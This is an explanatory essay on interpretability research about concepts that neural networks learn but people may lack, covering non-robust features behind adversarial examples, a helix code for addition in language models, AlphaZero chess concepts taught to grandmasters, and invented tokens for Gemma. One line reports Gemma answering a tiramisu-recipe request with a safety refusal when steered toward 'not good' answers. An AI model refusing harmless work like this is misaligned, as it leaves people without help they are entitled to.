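An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For example, a classifier can label a photograph of a dog "cat" after a change that a person wouldn't notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these errors occur because classifiers respond to real patterns in photographs that people don't notice. Many researchers had previously attributed the errors to chance patterns in the training sample or to the huge number of dimensions in an image.

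They define a feature as any function f that gives one number per image, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If y is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, a feature is useful when

E[y f(x)] > 0,

and robust when it remains useful after the most harmful change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose a feature averages 0.5 on dogs and −0.5 on cats, so its usefulness is 0.5. If the allowed changes to an image can shift the feature's value by at most 0.1, its usefulness is still 0.4 in the worst case, and the feature is robust. If they can shift the value by 2, the worst case is −1.5, so the feature helps on ordinary photographs but indicates the wrong class on altered ones. A faint pattern spread over the whole image could behave like this, because tiny changes to a thousand pixels can add up to a large change in the feature's value.

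To test whether such features are real, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the non-robust features fitted the labels:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training photograph x, they chose a new class t. In one version they picked t at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, such as turning every dog into a cat.
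3. They searched within a small distance ε of x for the image x′ that the classifier most confidently assigned to t.
4. They stored x′ with the label t. A person who looks at the result sees a dog labelled "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier on these images alone, and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

They did the same with a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
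|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gives stronger evidence despite its lower score, because a classifier that relied on visible shapes would learn from that training set to label dogs as cats, and would get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. The 43.7% must therefore come mostly from the faint patterns. In the random version, the changes may have added slight visible traces of the new class, though Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis that found this effect to be small.

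Not every adversarial example has this cause. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples from which a new classifier could learn nothing that generalized. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

Other replies address how alien the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) shows images that contain only non-robust features, which look like noise. But *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many such features accompany visible ones and may be easier to interpret than they seem. For example, a faint pattern might be fine detail that appears wherever there is fur. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use these patterns in their own categories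 if they could see them.

Ilyas and colleagues studied classifiers trained on labels, and that training favors any pattern that separates the classes. Compression favors such patterns less. The alterations move an image by no more than ε, so a lossy code that allows errors of that size could drop the pattern entirely. The experiment shows that useful features can be invisible to people, but not that an unsupervised compressor would learn them.

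### Sines and cosines for whole numbers

A unit can also look strange because the system encodes something familiar in an unusual way. The best-known examples come from small networks that researchers trained on modular addition. With a modulus of 10, for instance, 7 + 5 = 2, because 12 divided by 10 leaves a remainder of 2. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that earlier researchers found these networks generalise when they arrange the numbers in a circle. Some of the networks then add numbers by adding angles, a method known as the Clock algorithm.

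With a modulus of 10, each step around the circle is 36 degrees, and the code for a number is the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 7 is at 252 degrees, so its code is (−0.31, −0.95). The number 5 is at 180 degrees, so its code is (−1, 0). A network can work out the code for the sum from these four values:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = (−0.95)(−1) + (−0.31)(0) = 0.95

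The point (0.31, 0.95) is at 72 degrees, which is the position of 2.

The last digit of a number is a human concept, but the individual units don't match one. The cosine is positive for numbers that end in 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2, and no ordinary word covers that set. The grouping is also partly arbitrary, because rotating the two axes would give units that are positive for other digits without losing any information.

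#### The helix in language models

The small networks learned from correct answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similar code in three language models trained to predict text. They tested the models on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

In GPT-J, activations for successive numbers repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and also changed steadily with the size of the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the activation vector for a number a as

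h = C B(a), where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

and C is a matrix fitted to the data. B(a) has nine entries: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each period. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring. In the example of 7 + 5, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, 2. On the circle with period 100, 7 is at 25.2 degrees and 5 is at 18, and their sum of 43.2 degrees is the position of 12.

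GPT-J has 28 layers. A few components, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the codes for the two numbers to the end of the problem. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into the code for the sum, and later layers turn that code into an answer.

To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, such as 3 + 5 instead of 7 + 5. They replaced the activation for the wrong number with the fitted helix for the right one and measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the full activation for the right number. Using the nine directions that captured the most variance instead raised it by 6.13, so the helix captured something that those directions missed.

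The helix only partly explains how these models represent numbers. It did worse than the nine directions on dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. Other researchers have argued that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm.

The helix is this section's clearest example of compression producing an unfamiliar code, because the models developed it by predicting text. Human notation probably still influenced it, since periods of 2, 5 and 10 suit numbers written in decimal.

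How strange the units look also depends on the method. Peng and colleagues describe a study that used sparse units, similar to SAE latents, to follow a language model as it added 36 and 59. One unit stood for a last digit of 5 and another for adding roughly 40 to roughly 50. Together they gave 95, and both are easy for people to describe.

### Chess plans that surprised grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could still be predicted accurately from its activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

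AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and looked for the direction v with the smallest ‖v‖₁ such that

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t,

where zₜ⁺ is the network's activation vector in the preferred continuation and zₜ⁻ is the one in a worse continuation. This is the same measure of size as in an SAE's penalty. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so the method presumably also requires a margin.) Each direction is a candidate for the idea behind a plan. To favour advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

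#### Two filters

To filter out candidates of little use, Schut and colleagues first tested whether they could teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero. This version agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the candidate. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with that of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

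To test for novelty, they then collected the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games and on grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in each set. A candidate passed if, for every number of directions they tried, those from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the same number from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, and fewer than 2% passed both filters. An idea that passes the novelty test is unusual in human games, but players may know it and choose not to use it.

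#### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. They tried about four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
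|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but with eight rises, two falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles, it must be at least 0.32. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, though the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

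In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated to the same square. That weakness later allowed White to give up the queen for a long-term advantage, a plan that would otherwise have lost. Grandmasters know each part of this plan, but AlphaZero combines and times the parts in a new way. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

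Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have helped rule out these possibilities, but the study made that comparison only for the student program.

The AlphaZero study is evidence that a system can have useful concepts that are new to experts, and that experts can learn at least some of them. But it isn't evidence that compression would produce such concepts, because AlphaZero's training rewarded winning rather than compression.

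Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may use different concepts, or they may represent the same ones in a form that the test could not detect.

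### Telling an unfamiliar concept from noise

A unit that nobody can describe may represent something people have overlooked, or it may be noise. Four checks help to distinguish these cases, although no single check is conclusive either way.

A unit that reflects the data or the task should appear again when researchers change the random seed or the model. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool one network. The same kind of alteration most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images, which suggests that different networks use similar faint patterns. The helix appeared in all three language models. By contrast, Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the known failures of SAEs. But a real mechanism need not appear in every network. Some small networks do modular addition by a different but valid method, called the Pizza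 algorithm.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* sets three conditions for saying that activations represent a property: the activations must carry information about it, the model must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the model mistake an input for one that has the property. There is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix, since removing the helix's directions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation. But an effect on behaviour is not enough, because adversarial bugs also change a classifier's behaviour and correspond to no general pattern in the data.

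**Does it predict new cases?** This check separates non-robust features from adversarial bugs, because only the non-robust features helped a new classifier label ordinary photographs. For the helix, numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark had left out of the original fit also lay along the curve. When they fitted the same formula to the numbers in a shuffled order, the result had no causal effect on addition, so the formula is not so flexible that it would fit any arrangement of the numbers.

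**Can people learn it?** If people can classify new examples after seeing some, the unit has a pattern they can grasp, even if they can't put it into words. The grandmasters' results are evidence of this kind. Failure is harder to interpret, because people may lack the eyesight, memory or training needed to recognize a real pattern. Non-robust features pass the other three checks, but nobody in these studies learned to see them.

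*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a model but that nobody could translate into human terms. It proposes a conjecture called explanatory optimism. The weaker form holds that, given enough time and good tools, people could understand most of the important behaviour of such models. The paper does not argue that the conjecture is true, but notes that interpretability research depends on something like it.

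### New words for machine concepts

If a concept passes these checks and has no name, people still need a way to refer to it. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing a word. They argue that a successful word is specific enough to be informative but general enough to reuse, and that people can combine it with words they already know. They accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept if the description is long enough, but they consider this impractical, since nobody would want to describe a house in full every time they mentioned one.

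They tried the idea on Gemma by adding a new token to its vocabulary and training only that token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. Each training example had a prompt containing the new token, a preferred response and a rejected one.

The model learned a human concept from two of the words. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for answers of several hundred words, it never produced the requested length, but it often did with a new word in place of "ensure". They also asked it to guess a number from 1 to 9. Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number in 100 guesses, whereas random guessing has a 69% chance in ten. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

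A third word was meant to convey a concept in the other direction, from the model to people. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used this word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored the new answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" ones. For a tiramisu recipe, the "good" answer was effusive, and the "not good" one was a refusal on safety grounds.

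These trials show that a new word can control a model and combine with words such as "extremely" and "not". They are weaker evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts this way. The researchers defined the third word in advance as whatever Gemma scored highly, and they didn't test whether people could use the word to predict Gemma's scores.

### Searching for concepts that nobody specified

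Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best at finding concepts that nobody has named yet. They accept that SAEs have often done badly with concepts chosen beforehand. In one study of 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents cannot contain information that the activations lack. In another study, which covered 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did.

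In discovery, the researcher doesn't start with a concept. To find out what makes people click on headlines, researchers trained an SAE on vectors representing the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or asking a language model directly, and raters found them more helpful. In another study, a unit for "rabbit" was active when a language model had finished only the first line of a couplet, which suggested that the model had already planned to end the second line with that word. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model.

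However, Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" whenever the researcher could not have specified it in advance. For example, everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks. These successes are therefore not evidence that SAEs find concepts people lack.

Peng and colleagues also discuss objections from researchers who think the most important problems, such as controlling what a model does, involve known concepts. Others object that the contrast between known and unknown concepts is too sharp, because newer methods have improved SAEs' results on known ones.

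The design of an SAE also limits what it can find. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and that each has its own direction. The circle of last digits has no single direction, so an SAE would have to split it into several features.

To find concepts that people lack, researchers would also have to keep the latents that no phrase fits, and test whether they recur, affect behaviour and predict new cases. They could then show people examples of the latents that pass, as Schut and colleagues did with chess positions, and see whether those people learn to recognise new examples.
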